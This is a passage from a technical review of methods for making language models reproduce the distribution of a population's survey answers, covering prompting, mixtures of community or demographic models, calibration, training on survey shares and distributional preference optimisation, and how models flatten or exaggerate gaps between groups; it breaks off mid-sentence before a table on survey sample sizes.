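Forcing a model to choose a multiple-choice letter may exaggerate how narrow its answers are. *Narrowing the Horizon* (2026) cites evidence that results can change a great deal when free text replaces fixed options. But models also tend to be narrow when they write freely. Zhang, Milli and colleagues found that models' everyday replies leaned towards secular values and self-expression. They tried temperatures of 0, 0.5 and 1 and found no consistent relation between temperature and the range of values. Random changes in wording don't necessarily change the values a reply expresses. The lean was weaker in French, Italian and Portuguese, and some models produced more traditional replies in Hindi.

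*Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge* (Yang, Wenger and So, 2026) directly compared free text from models and people on three creative tasks: thinking of unusual uses for an object, listing unrelated words and writing Harry Potter fan fiction. A program turned each response into a point so that similar texts lay close together. The team counted a human response as covered if at least one model response fell within a set distance of it. If people suggested using a rope to lasso cattle, make a swing or replace a belt, a model that wrote only about lassos and swings would not cover the belt idea.

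To allow for chance, they ran the same test with a second group of people, using as many responses as the models had written:

| Share of human responses covered | Unusual uses | Unrelated words | Fan fiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models, temperature 0.3 | 21% | 22% | 40% |
| Models, temperature 1 | 50% | 55% | 53% |
| Other people | 89% | 89% | 89% |

Models covered common responses better than unusual ones. In the fan fiction, the passages that one model missed were more likely to include characters from outside the Harry Potter books or to use fragmentary prose. Pooling responses from several models improved coverage, but each added model helped less, and the pool still covered less than the second group of people did.

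The percentages depend on how close two texts must be to count as similar. On the unusual-uses task, models covered 21% as much as people did under the strictest setting and 60% under the loosest. They covered less than people at every setting. However, Yang and colleagues tested five instruction-tuned models, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, and no base models, so they cannot tell how much of the gap comes from alignment training. Creative variety is also different from disagreement, since two people can suggest different uses for a rope and agree on every political question.

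### One reply with several views

Aligned models' answers may vary less partly because each answer covers more views. Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024), in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, argue that aligned models often combine in one reply what a base model spreads over many. A base model might answer a controversial question with "yes" in one sample and "no" in the next. If its aligned version explains both sides every time, its replies are more alike even though each contains more views. This is compatible with the RLHF formula, because if raters score balanced replies highest, training will concentrate the model's output on them.

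Lake and colleagues sampled five replies to each of 434 controversial questions from versions of Llama 2 7B. Alignment raised word overlap between replies to the same question from 0.17 to 0.36, on a scale from 0 to 1. The average reply also became about 11 times longer, and its helpfulness, as scored by GPT-4, rose from 2.2 to 4.8 out of 5. Most of the base model's replies took one side, while the aligned model presented both sides much more often.

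On 50 other open-ended questions, the base-model replies that contained a lot of content missing from the aligned replies were mostly unhelpful, and the helpful ones largely repeated what the aligned model had already covered. Showing the base model three examples of good assistant replies in its prompt also made its answers longer and more alike. Some of the narrowing may therefore come from answering like an assistant, whether a model learns to do so from training or from a prompt.

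This is a good reason not to treat repetition as proof that a model has suppressed views, but the test was small. A view that appears in 10% of a base model's replies will be missing from 59% of sets of five samples, so the team could easily have overlooked less common positions. Newer models' open-ended replies also lean towards secular values, which wouldn't happen if the models reliably balanced the alternatives.

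Fuller replies also cannot explain the survey results, because a model that must choose one option cannot present both sides. Lake and colleagues conclude that alignment increases Overton pluralism and reduces distributional pluralism. This trade-off may suit someone making up their own mind, but a city planner still wouldn't know what share of people hold each view.

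## How models are made to reproduce a population's answers

Methods for restoring a population's spread of answers differ mainly in how much human data they need. A prompt needs none, while some kinds of training use thousands of survey questions. More data has usually produced a closer match to the population. But part of the gain often comes from the model learning to spread out its answers rather than learning what a particular group thinks.

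### Prompts that name a group

The simplest method is to tell the model whose answers to give. *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data* (Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues, 2025) tested three ways of wording this on base models. To describe people in the American South, for example, the prompt gave the region as the answer to an earlier survey question, as a first-person statement, or as an instruction to answer as someone who lives there. On OpinionQA, Llama 2 7B had an average Wasserstein distance of 0.173 to 0.195 from the answers of 22 American groups, compared with 0.178 for a guess spread evenly across the answer options. Llama 3 70B scored 0.138 with the question format but 0.209 with the instruction format.

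A stricter test is whether the right group label works better than a wrong one. In *Specializing Large Language Models to Simulate Survey Response Distributions for Global Populations*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2025) replaced the country in each prompt with a random one and scored similarity to real answers as one minus the Jensen–Shannon divergence. Llama 3 8B Instruct scored 0.613 with the right country and 0.599 with a random one, the largest gain among seven models. Suh and colleagues found something similar for education. Real Americans' answers differ more the further apart their education levels are, but Llama 2 7B's answers didn't follow this pattern when the education level in the prompt changed.

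A group label helps only a little more when the model is asked for percentages. Kambhatla, Gautam and colleagues (2025), in *Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision*, tested 15 models on 92 questions from OpinionQA, the World Values Survey and a global survey about science and health. Among the five models in their main results, naming the group raised the average alignment score for stated percentages from 80.1 to 81.1 out of 100. With repeated sampling, the average stayed at 64.0. These models all date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may respond better to a group label.

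### Mixtures of group answers

If everyone belongs to exactly one group, the population's answer distribution is the average of the groups' distributions, weighted by size. Wu and Bodhwani write this as

P_H(y | x) = Σ w(g) P_H(y | x, g)

where w(g) is group g's share of the population. A system can therefore estimate each group's answers separately and combine them. Differences between the groups then produce a spread of answers, even if the model gives nearly the same answer every time for any one group.

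Feng, Sorensen and colleagues (2024), in *Modular Pluralism*, did this with small models that each imitate a community. They trained six copies of Mistral 7B on left-leaning, centrist or right-leaning text from news outlets and social media. The system answers a survey question in three steps:

1. Each community model writes a comment on the question.
2. The main model reads the question with one comment at a time and assigns a probability to each option.
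3. The system averages the six distributions, using weights such as each community's share of the population.

On GlobalOpinionQA, this reduced the average Jensen–Shannon distance for the base version of Llama 2 13B from 0.329 to 0.274, and for the aligned version from 0.322 to 0.286. Feng and colleagues report an average reduction of 14.9%. Their community text was mostly Western, and the reduction was 25.8% for the United States but only 9.3% for Nigeria. For the base version of Llama 2 13B, the distance from Nigerian answers rose from 0.274 to 0.296. Adding a community model trained on descriptions of African culture reduced the distance for African countries by 6.7%.

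Jo objects that the method assumes each community model represents its community well, which is hard to test. Suh and colleagues also got poor results from it on OpinionQA. It misidentified the most common answer 55.6% of the time, down from 72.7% with a plain prompt, but its Wasserstein distance was 0.285, far worse than guessing that every option is equally common. They attribute this partly to the instruction-tuned main model, which puts most of its probability on one option.

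*Demographic Pluralism* replaces the community models with demographic groups and allows for disagreement inside each group. It also has three stages:

1. **Groups.** The system always uses age and gender, and a language model adds education, religion or ethnicity if they seem relevant to the question. The system lists every combination and estimates its size by multiplying national percentages. If 30% of a country has a degree and 20% belongs to a religious minority, it estimates that 6% are graduates from that minority. It then removes impossible or implausible combinations and rescales the rest.
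2. **Perspectives.** For each group, a language model invents a typical person and writes several different views that someone like this might hold on the question.
3. **Answers.** A model reads each view with the question and assigns a probability to each option. The system averages the views within each group, then averages the groups.

The 6% in the first stage is right only if education and religion are unrelated, which they often aren't. But the method uses no survey answers, so it can run where nobody has asked the question. These are the Jensen–Shannon distances on GlobalOpinionQA for four open models with at most 14 billion parameters:

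| Model | Prompt naming the country | Modular Pluralism | Demographic Pluralism, weighted by size | Demographic Pluralism, equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 0.322 | 0.329 | 0.288 | 0.287 |
| Phi-3.5 | 0.418 | 0.337 | 0.275 | 0.267 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.391 | 0.355 | 0.275 | 0.268 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.408 | 0.337 | 0.284 | 0.276 |

Together with results on a subset of questions about health and the environment, the reductions relative to Modular Pluralism range from 8.4% to 26.4%.

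Most of the benefit on GlobalOpinionQA seems to come from writing several views per group. In countries where the team could check individual survey records, Qwen2.5's distance from the national answers was 0.211 with several views and 0.314 with one. The distance from the demographic groups' answers also fell, from 0.381 to 0.267, so the national improvement wasn't just errors cancelling out. Qwen3 32B wrote more elaborate personas than the original model, but using them raised the distance slightly, from 0.268 to 0.279.

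The comparison with plain prompting is hard to interpret because the team read the probabilities at a temperature of 0.1, which turns a 60/40 preference into about 98/2. Each view therefore produces nearly a single answer, and the spread comes from averaging many views. Plain prompting involves no such averaging, so a higher temperature might have closed part of the gap.

The success of equal weights is surprising, because weighting by size gives exactly the right result if the group estimates and sizes are correct. Equal weights can do better only if some of those numbers are wrong. Suppose one group makes up 80% of the population, and 70% of that group would answer "yes", compared with 30% of everyone else. The true national share is 62%. If a model wrongly estimates 90% for the large group, weighting by size gives 78%, while equal weights give 60%. The team found that larger groups tended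 to have larger errors, particularly in poorer countries. Still, equal weights reduced the distance by at most 0.008, and weights that favoured small groups did almost as well. These results are not evidence that equal weights are fairer, which is a moral question.

### Correcting a model's percentages

Someone with a few real survey results can use them to correct a model's output without changing the model. Kambhatla and colleagues paired the share a model gave each option with the share of people who chose it. In their illustration, the model estimates that 60% of people trust doctors and nurses "a lot", but the real figure is 25%. They fitted a regression to many such pairs to convert the model's shares into human ones, then applied it to every option of a new question and rescaled the results to sum to one.

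For the five main models, with no group in the prompt, the average alignment scores were:

| How the team obtained the model's distribution | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Stated percentages | 80.1 | 85.1 |
| Five answers to the same prompt | 64.0 | 84.6 |
| One answer to each of five paraphrases | 64.1 | 84.6 |

The correction raised the score by an average of 16.3 points across all 15 models and every kind of prompt. One to ten survey distributions were usually enough to learn it.

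It is less clear how much the corrected figures still depend on the model. On the World Values Survey, nine of the 15 corrected scores behind these averages were exactly 80.3, although they came from four different models. That would happen if the regression had learned to return nearly the same shares whatever the model answered. An even guess can also score well on this measure; it scored 0.85 in the car-free streets example. The main results don't include an even guess for comparison. The correction probably works largely by flattening overconfident answers.

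This would also explain why it helped some groups and hurt others. Averaged over the five models, the score for Central Africa rose from 69.7 to 81.1, but the score for Australia and New Zealand fell from 85.6 to 82.6. The regression pools all groups, so it can make a good estimate worse while improving the average.

### Training on survey shares

With more survey data, developers can train the model itself. For each question and group, let p(i) be the share of people who choose option i and q(i) the model's probability for that option's letter. Training minimises the cross-entropy:

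L = −Σ p(i) ln q(i)

This is the same kind of penalty that base models learn from, and it is lowest when the model's probabilities equal the human shares. The amount by which it exceeds its value at q = p is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. Since ln x is never greater than x − 1,

−KL = Σ p(i) ln(q(i)/p(i)) ≤ Σ p(i) (q(i)/p(i) − 1) = Σ q(i) − Σ p(i) = 0

The divergence is therefore never negative, and it is zero only when every q(i) equals p(i). The human shares are fixed, so minimising the cross-entropy and minimising the KL divergence lead to the same model. For the 50/30/20 split over car-free streets, the values are:

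| Model's probabilities | Cross-entropy | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|
| 50 / 30 / 20 | 1.03 | 0 |
| 33 / 33 / 33 | 1.10 | 0.07 |
| 70 / 20 / 10 | 1.12 | 0.09 |
| 98 / 1 / 1 | 2.31 | 1.28 |

Each training step pushes an option's logit in proportion to p(i) − q(i), where p(i) is the share of people who chose the option and q(i) is the probability the model gives it. If the model gives broad expansion 98%, training lowers that probability and raises the other two until all three match the human shares. RLHF usually keeps shifting the probabilities beyond that point.

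Suh and colleagues built a dataset called SubPOP to train models this way. It has 3,362 questions, of which 3,229 come from American Trends Panel polls that OpinionQA doesn't include. The other 133 come from the General Social Survey, a separate American survey run by the research organisation NORC, and serve only for testing. The team trained four base models on the answers of 22 groups and measured the Wasserstein distance on questions the models hadn't seen:

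| Model | OpinionQA, best prompt | OpinionQA, after training | General Social Survey, best prompt | General Social Survey, after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.173 | 0.106 | 0.206 | 0.121 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.170 | 0.102 | 0.194 | 0.113 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.153 | 0.096 | 0.175 | 0.115 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.138 | 0.094 | 0.160 | 0.096 |

The paper reports reductions of up to 46%, but the figures in the table show 32% to 42% compared with the best prompt for each model. Guessing evenly across the answers scores 0.178 on OpinionQA and 0.208 on the General Social Survey, while resampling the human respondents scores about 0.03. The trained models are therefore roughly halfway between guessing and the best possible result.

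After training, Llama 3 70B was only slightly better on OpinionQA than a model a tenth of its size. The amount of data mattered more, though with diminishing returns. A quarter of the training set produced 72% to 78% of the total improvement. Suh and colleagues extend the trend to estimate that 25 times as much data, or about 80,000 questions, would bring Mistral 7B to 0.07. This estimate is very uncertain because the trend covers only a fourfold range of dataset sizes.

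Cao and colleagues used the KL loss to train models on World Values Survey answers to 150 questions from 46 countries. They tested seven models with 7 to 32 billion parameters on new questions, new countries or both. Training raised the average similarity score of Llama 3 8B Instruct from 0.613 to 0.823.

The trained model kept about four-fifths of this gain, scoring 0.786, even when the prompt named a random country. It had mainly learned how answers to such questions are usually distributed, and to a lesser extent how countries differ. Cao and colleagues also found that the answers from all their models, trained or not, varied less between countries than people's do. They advise against relying on such models to simulate survey results for now.

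Llama 3 8B Instruct had similarity scores of 0.777 to 0.890 on the five test sets when trained with a KL loss, and 0.746 to 0.809 when trained with a cross-entropy loss. The two losses should be equivalent if both use the full distribution of human answers, so the cross-entropy version may have had a different target, such as the most common answer alone.

### Spectrum Tuning

Training on survey answer letters produces a specialised tool. Sorensen, Newman and colleagues tried to teach the more general skill of matching whatever distribution a prompt describes. They collected more than 90 tasks from over 40 sources. About half of the training texts were data from individuals, such as one person's survey answers or ratings of chatbot replies. Others contained poems in a set form or draws from a known random process.

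Most training texts open with a description of the task, followed by several examples from the same source in random order. The model learns to predict only the examples' outputs, such as survey answers, and not the description or the questions. It has only the description to use when it predicts the first output, so it minimizes expected loss by spreading probability over all the outputs that fit, in proportion to their frequency. For later outputs, it can also use the earlier examples, for instance to infer that a respondent is religious. A fifth of the texts omit the description, so the model can use only the examples.

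The method needs individual answers rather than published percentages. The team trained the model on the data only once, because training repeatedly on the same answers can cause a model to start memorising them.

On seven datasets that weren't in the training data, the team compared three tuned models, with 8 to 14 billion parameters, against their base versions. Spectrum Tuning reduced the Jensen–Shannon divergence in 10 of 21 comparisons, made no significant difference in 10 and increased it in one. On GlobalOpinionQA, the divergence fell from 0.094 to 0.077 for Gemma 3 12B and from 0.108 to 0.091 for Llama 3.1 8B, and stayed about the same for Qwen3 14B. The gains were modest, but ordinary instruction tuning made all three models worse on the same questions.

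The divergences are calculated only over valid answers, so they understate the practical advantage over base models. Spectrum Tuning raised the probability of a valid answer from about half to more than 90%. On tasks with many correct solutions, when the models had only a description, it raised the average number of different valid answers in 100 attempts from 5.8 to 36.7.

The results also depended on the kind and amount of training data. When the team trained on about 3,900 texts about ordinary knowledge and reasoning tasks, the average divergence was 0.111, worse than the 0.083 of the base models without this training. A sample of the same size from their own collection gave 0.086. Only the full collection of about 38,800 texts improved on the base models, with a divergence of 0.069. On general ability tests, the tuned models performed like base models and therefore worse than ordinary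 instruction-tuned ones. They are better suited to generating varied data or predicting people's answers than to replacing a chatbot.

### Learning from choices between replies

Developers often have raters' choices between pairs of replies instead of survey shares. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) learns from such pairs but, like RLHF, tends to exaggerate the majority's lead when raters disagree. In *No Preference Left Behind*, Yao, Cai and colleagues (2024) found that DPO made models increasingly favour the replies the majority preferred over those the minority preferred.

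Their alternative, Group Distributional Preference Optimization (GDPO), has the model choose an opinion before it writes a reply:

P(reply | question) = Σ P(opinion | question) × P(reply | question, opinion)

The sum runs over the possible opinions. One part of the training loss is the KL divergence between the probability the model gives each opinion and the share of the group that holds it. The other part is a DPO loss that compares replies given one opinion. In the car-free streets example, once the model has chosen "expand broadly", training rewards the reply that argues for expansion. Residents who oppose expansion no longer count against that reply, because their choices train what the model writes after choosing "keep current access".

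The team used GPT-3.5 to turn GlobalOpinionQA questions into short dialogues and trained a separate model for each of three countries. The Jensen–Shannon distances for Pythia 2.8B were:

| Training | United States | Pakistan | South Africa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.122 | 0.126 | 0.137 |
| DPO | 0.352 | 0.328 | 0.386 |
| GDPO | 0.068 | 0.083 | 0.087 |

The closer match came from the KL part of the loss, since the DPO part alone did little to bring the opinions closer to the group's shares. GDPO therefore needs an estimate of how common each opinion is, just as training on survey shares does. The datasets already labelled each reply with an opinion or a star rating, but ordinary collections of rater choices don't include such labels.

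The distances also describe only the model's stated opinion. GPT-4o found that opinion in only 57% to 59% of the replies, so the views in the replies could be distributed quite differently. The dialogues for the United States all came from 469 questions, and some test items may have been rewordings of training items. The other model in the study was GPT-2 Large, with 774 million parameters. Both models are very small and old, so the figures may not carry over to current systems.

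Halpern and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, keep reward models but use several. They call a weighted set of reward functions pairwise calibrated if, for any two replies, the total weight of the functions that score one reply higher equals the share of annotators who prefer that reply. If 60% of annotators prefer reply A to reply B, functions with 60% of the total weight should score A higher. Developers can then train one model per function and pick a model at random according to the weights. Even if each model almost always gives the reply its function scores higher, the mixture gives A about 60% of the time.

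The method doesn't require knowing who the annotators are or which groups they belong to. Halpern and colleagues prove that the number of functions needed for an average error of ε grows no faster than 1/ε. They also prove that leaving out functions with extreme preferences keeps the set nearly calibrated, and that such a set can be learned from a limited number of comparisons.

With three or more answers, however, matching every pair doesn't guarantee matching the shares of people's first choices. Imagine two cities ranking the options for car-free streets:

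| | Half of residents | The other half |
|---|---|---|
| City 1 | Expand, exemptions, keep | Keep, exemptions, expand |
| City 2 | Exemptions, expand, keep | Keep, expand, exemptions |

In both cities, residents split 50/50 on every pair of options, but nobody in the first city ranks exemptions first, while half the residents of the second do. A set of reward functions matching one city's preferences would be perfectly pairwise calibrated for the other and still give the wrong distribution of answers. Pairwise calibration is therefore a weaker condition than distributional pluralism, although it preserves much more disagreement than a single reward model does.

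### New questions, topics and groups

A model that only reproduces surveys it has already seen isn't very useful, since anyone can read the results. *Distribution Shift Alignment Helps LLMs Simulate Survey Response Distributions* (2025) distinguishes two more realistic situations. Sometimes a researcher has a few answers to a new question and can train the model further on them. Otherwise, the model has to apply what it learned from other questions or respondents.

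Transfer to new groups seems to work fairly well. Suh and colleagues tested Llama 2 7B on age groups that weren't among its 22 training groups. Training closed an average of 44.7% of the gap between prompting and the best possible result for these groups, compared with 46.7% for the groups it had trained on. The trained model also reproduced the pattern of larger differences between more distant education levels, even though its training data included only two of the six levels. But the model had indirect information about young people, because young Democrats and young Southerners had contributed to the answer shares it trained on for Democrats and the South.

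Predicting answers to new questions can be harder than predicting a new country's answers to familiar ones. Llama 3 8B Instruct, trained by Cao and colleagues, had similarity scores of 0.881 and 0.890 for familiar questions in new countries, but only 0.777 to 0.784 for new questions. For a familiar question, a model can get close by returning something like the average of the answers from countries it has seen. The gap between familiar and new questions was only about 0.01 for the three Qwen models in the same study, so its size seems to depend on the model.

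Jo trained a very small model, Llama 3.2 1B Instruct, on OpinionQA with the cross-entropy loss and tested it on new questions. Training reduced the average Wasserstein distance from 0.22 to 0.12 on the training questions and 0.13 on unseen ones, so the model had not simply memorised the answers. A better temperature alone had reduced the distance to 0.17, so over half of the gain could be achieved just by spreading the answers more. Jo split the questions at random, so an unseen question could come from the same poll as very similar training questions.

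To test whether training transfers between topics, Jo trained the model on one of eight at a time and tested it on the others. In all but one combination, training brought the answers closer to people's. The largest improvements came when the model was trained on COVID-19 or politics and tested on trust in institutions, or trained on technology and tested on the culture around it. Training on one topic probably helps with related ones, but training on almost any topic can make a model less certain, and the experiment doesn't separate these two effects.

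Training on survey answers doesn't always beat methods that use none. *Demographic Pluralism* includes a comparison on 1,191 GlobalOpinionQA questions, after training each model on 730 others with the method of Cao and colleagues. The Jensen–Shannon distances were:

| Model | Prompt naming the country | Trained on survey shares | Demographic Pluralism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 0.327 | 0.217 | 0.292 |
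| Phi-3.5 | 0.417 | 0.362 | 0.272 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.394 | 0.539 | 0.270 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.406 | 0.314 | 0.281 |

Training produced both the best and the worst results in the table. After training, Qwen2.5 did worse than it did with a plain prompt, which didn't happen to any of the seven models that Cao and colleagues trained. This may be partly due to the temperature. If the team also read the trained models' probabilities at a temperature of 0.1, it sharpened distributions that training had fitted at a temperature of 1. A fairer test would use a suitable temperature for each method.

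Open-ended answers are even harder to reproduce. Jo trained the same small model on 10% of a dataset from the game show *Family Feud*, in which 100 people answer questions such as what people read besides books. On unseen questions, the average total variation distance fell only from 0.74 to 0.67. The share of these questions for which the model produced none of the answers people had given fell from 30% to 20%.

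Both kinds of training also changed the model's performance on unrelated tasks. After training on OpinionQA, the model answered fewer questions correctly in most subjects of MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Jo suggests that learning to spread probability over option letters made the model less certain about letters in general. Training on *Family Feud* improved its MMLU results but made its writing worse. The model cut off about a third of its short stories early and told jokes without the punchline. Training may disrupt the other abilities of a model this small more than usual, but the results are a reason to train a separate model to predict survey answers and let an assistant query it when someone asks what a population thinks.

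## Using answer distributions to compare what groups think

Opinion-gap analysis compares two answer distributions for the same question. In Pew's 2018 survey, for example, 66% of Democrats and 36% of Republicans called education spending a top priority, a gap of 30 percentage points. Analysts can also compare two countries, a public with its officials or experts, or a public with a language model. If a question has several options, they can report the gap for each one or summarise the gaps with a distance measure, but a distance doesn't show which group is more in favour.

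A consensus answer can't show these gaps because it is the same for everyone. Giving each group its own majority answer reveals a gap only when the majorities differ, and even then it doesn't show the gap's size. In the earlier tram example, the majority in both cities said "build it" despite a gap of 43 points. If 51% had been in favour in one city and 49% in the other, the majority answers would have differed, but the gap would have been only 2 points.

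In the vaccination example, the health department could tell where to send the mobile clinic from the 20-point gap in the share of willing adults who couldn't easily reach a clinic.

A legislator might want to know how far a planned vote is from opinion in the district. In *When Do Legislators Represent Their Constituents?*, Matsusaka (2025) used referendum results to check whether 4,192 votes by legislators on 33 laws in 10 American states matched the majority view in their districts. They matched 66% of the time, compared with about 50% if legislators had tossed a coin. This measure treats a vote against 51% of the district the same as a vote against 95%. Louwerse and Andeweg (2020) list the choice between comparing single positions and comparing whole distributions as one of the main ones in such research.

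Legislators may also misjudge what their constituents think. Broockman and Skovron (2017), in *Bias In Perceptions of Public Opinion Among Political Elites*, analysed 3,765 politicians' perceptions of local opinion on nine issues. In 2012 and 2014, politicians of both parties greatly overestimated local support for conservative policies. Better estimates could correct such mistakes, but they might not change many votes. Matsusaka found that legislators' own ideology explained their votes better than their constituents' opinions did.

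### Why gaps are harder to estimate than levels

Suppose 60% of group A and 40% of group B support a policy. The last three rows below are equally accurate about each group:

| Estimate for A | Estimate for B | Error in each share | Estimated gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40% | 0 points | 20 points |
| 64% | 36% | 4 points | 28 points |
| 56% | 44% | 4 points | 12 points |
| 64% | 44% | 4 points | 20 points |

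The error in the estimated gap between groups A and B is the error in A's share minus the error in B's. If a model overestimates support by the same amount in both groups, the errors cancel and the estimated gap is still right. If the errors go in opposite directions, their sizes add up. Errors of 4 points in opposite directions would change a true gap of 20 points by 8 points, or 40%. If the true shares were 52% and 48%, errors of that size could make the less supportive group seem more supportive.

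When one group's positions are known exactly, as with legislators' recorded votes, any error in the estimate of public opinion produces an equally large error in the estimated gap between legislators and the public, because there is no second error to cancel it or add to it.

Gaps between survey groups are also less certain than the shares themselves. For two independent random samples, the 95% margin of error for the gap is

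1.96 × √(p(A)(1 − p(A))/n(A) + p(B)(1 − p(B))/n(B))

If each group has 250 people, and 60% of one group and 40% of the other choose an answer, the margin of error is 6.1 points for each share and 8.6 points for the difference between them.

The margin of error is much larger for narrow groups. *Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation* (2026) defined groups by combining three demographic characteristics and required at least 10 respondents per group, which just over 60% of the groups had. If 10 respondents split evenly on an answer, the margin is roughly 31 points for the share who chose it and 44 points for the gap between two such groups. Samples this small can't show whether a model's estimate of a 20-point gap is right.

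### Flattening and caricature

Simulated respondents can make groups look more alike than they are, which is called flattening, or more different, which is called caricature. Chae, Choi and colleagues (2026) devised a measure of both in *Cultural Divergence Preservation*. For each question, they average the countries' answer distributions and calculate each country's Jensen–Shannon divergence from that average. They then average these divergences over all countries and questions, and divide the result for simulated respondents by the result for real people. A ratio of 100% means the simulated countries differ as much as the real ones. A lower ratio indicates flattening, and a higher one indicates caricature.

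The team tested four open models on six World Values Survey questions, covering subjects such as abortion, trust and national pride, in Argentina, Australia, Germany, India, Kenya and the United States. They also used a 50-item personality test in three of these countries. Each model played 300 respondents per country with each of three kinds of prompt. These are the World Values Survey results for the largest model, Qwen3.5 27B:

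| What the prompt described | Average divergence from people's answers | Divergence between countries, relative to people |
|---|---|---|
| Only the country | 0.247 | 439% |
| A one-line persona expanded into a short profile | 0.123 | 61% |
| A detailed profile built from a fixed list of attributes | 0.085 | 27% |

Detailed profiles had the lowest average divergence from people's answers in six of the eight combinations of model and survey, but they also reduced the differences between countries the most. Across all four models and both surveys, the divergence between countries was 14% to 59% of the real figure with detailed profiles, 44% to 99% with short profiles, and 184% to 501% with country names alone.

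These percentages make the distortion look larger than it would in percentage points, because the divergence grows roughly with the square of the difference. When Chae and colleagues shrank every country's real difference from the average by 20%, the divergence fell to 62% of its original value. A result of 27% therefore means that differences are about half their real size, and 439% means that they are about twice their real size. A real gap of 20 points would become roughly 10 points in the first case and 40 in the second.

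Losing the differences between countries barely affects the usual accuracy scores. Replacing each country's real answers on the World Values Survey with the six-country average removes all the differences, but the average divergence from the real answers is only 0.022. That is 9.3% of the median for the models in the study and about a quarter of the best result in the table. Someone choosing a model by accuracy alone could easily pick one that is useless for comparing countries.

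The models may not be the only cause of the flattening. The method for creating detailed profiles drew attributes such as religion and income without regard to country, so simulated Kenyans and Germans had much the same backgrounds. The measure also ignores the direction of differences, so a model that swapped India's and Australia's answers would still score 100%.

A model can also show a gap between groups where none exists. In the earlier example about sex between unmarried adults, a model answering as a Russian greatly overstated how many Russians call it morally unacceptable. Durmus and colleagues report that Americans gave that answer about as often as Russians did. Comparing the model's figure for Russia with the American survey would therefore suggest a gap of 43 points when the real one is close to zero. Wu and Bodhwani recommend including questions that groups answer similarly,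 because a model that shows false differences on them is amplifying stereotypes.

The way a prompt identifies a group also matters. *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (2026) compared six common ways of signalling a user's background to seven models on writing and advice tasks. The results were highly correlated overall, but the choice of cue could change conclusions about differences between groups. Lutz, Sen and Ahnert (2025), in *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)*, found that using an interview format, or names to suggest a background, can reduce stereotyping.

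### Subgroups within one country

Differences within a country are harder to test because each group has fewer respondents. In *Can Persona-Prompted LLMs Emulate Subgroup Values?*, Tan, Liu and colleagues (2026) used the answers of 2,012 people in Singapore to 214 World Values Survey questions. They defined 98 subgroups by sex, age, ethnicity or religion, or by a pair of these, and used a subgroup's answers to a question only if at least 30 members had responded. They then had language models predict each subgroup's most common answer.

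GPT-4.1 was right 57.4% of the time on 48 of these subgroups. Seven open models with about 8 billion parameters or fewer averaged 45.0%. After training on the other 50 subgroups, their average rose to 62.4%, and the best, Sailor2 8B, reached 72.0%.

The 48 test subgroups were new combinations, such as Chinese Buddhists, but the questions were the same 214 used in training. The models had already seen the most common answers of Chinese people and of Buddhists. The models could also improve a lot by learning what Singaporeans in general say, and the main results don't include a baseline that gives every subgroup the national answer. On 49 questions, all the subgroups had the same most common answer.

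The errors were also uneven. Before training, the open models were right 38% of the time for Malays aged 35 to 44 and 49% of the time for Chinese people aged 16 to 24. Training narrowed the relative difference in accuracy between the best and worst subgroups from 24% to 18%. But Tan and colleagues also measured how far off the answers were, and by that measure the relative difference widened from 28% to about 34%. Uneven errors are a particular problem for gap analysis because they are less likely to cancel when one group's answers are subtracted from another's.

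Predicting only the most common answer also gives little information about the size of a gap between groups. In Singapore, men of every age most often said they were "not much" worried about a war, while women aged 35 and over most often said "very much". The difference in worry could be large, or it could be small but enough to change the most common answer. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that their prediction target leaves out minority views within subgroups, and suggest using full distributions in future.

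*Inference, Memory, or Stereotypes?* (Shor, Kennedy and Austin, 2026) compared 18 models with a large American election survey and found that the models relied heavily on each person's party. A model that does this would tend to exaggerate the gap between parties and understate other differences. Pew Research Center has also found that simulated respondents exaggerate subgroup differences. In Shor and colleagues' tests, the models did substantially worse on less common groups, such as Black Republicans. Reordering the details given about each person could change the overall estimate by 10 points or more.

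### Moral judgments by people and models

Researchers can measure the gap between a public and a model by putting the same question to both. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (Russo, Nozza and colleagues, 2026) did this with posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. GPT-4o-mini rewrote the posts in neutral language, and the team kept only those it could no longer identify as coming from the forum. This left 1,618 dilemmas with 51,776 human judgments, an average of 32 per dilemma. Each model judged each dilemma as many times as people had. The gap was the difference between the share of human judgments and the share of model judgments that called the behaviour acceptable.

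The average gap was about 25 points for OpenAI's models and 28 for Anthropic's. Mixing answers from ten models reduced it to 22. Gaps were small when people nearly agreed, but reached about 34 points for the OpenAI models and 30 for the mixture when people were almost evenly split.

Some very simple strategies would also achieve a gap of about 25 points. In an earlier version of *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025), the dilemmas are spread almost equally across five bands of agreement, from 50–60% to 90–100%, so the average majority is about 75%. Always giving the majority verdict would therefore produce an average gap of about 25 points, as would always splitting the judgments evenly. These models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

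The reasons also differed. A classifier extracted the values mentioned in each explanation, and the team grouped these values into 60 categories. The ten most common categories made up 81.6% of the models' mentions and 35.2% of people's. Autonomy alone accounted for 22.3% of the models' mentions and 5.5% of people's. So a model can match people's verdicts while relying on a much narrower set of reasons.

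Russo and colleagues then gave the models values to consider, sampled according to how often people mentioned them on similar topics. The average gap fell from 22 points to 8, and from 24 to 11 on 300 new dilemmas. For the most divisive dilemmas, they report that it fell from 31 points to 5. A 5-point gap is surprisingly low, since two samples of 32 judgments from the same evenly split population would differ by about 10 points on average. The team may have averaged across dilemmas before taking the difference.

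All these gaps are between models and the users of one English-language forum, so a different public could give different results. *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (2026) found that country of residence and social characteristics explained similar amounts of the variation in how closely models matched individual Europeans. Comparing a model only with national averages would miss much of this variation.

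### Using an estimated gap to plan a survey

An estimated gap can help a health agency decide which questions to ask and which groups to sample more heavily. The size of the gap matters here because smaller gaps require more respondents. These are the numbers needed for an 80% chance of detecting each gap in the worked example, at the usual 5% significance level:

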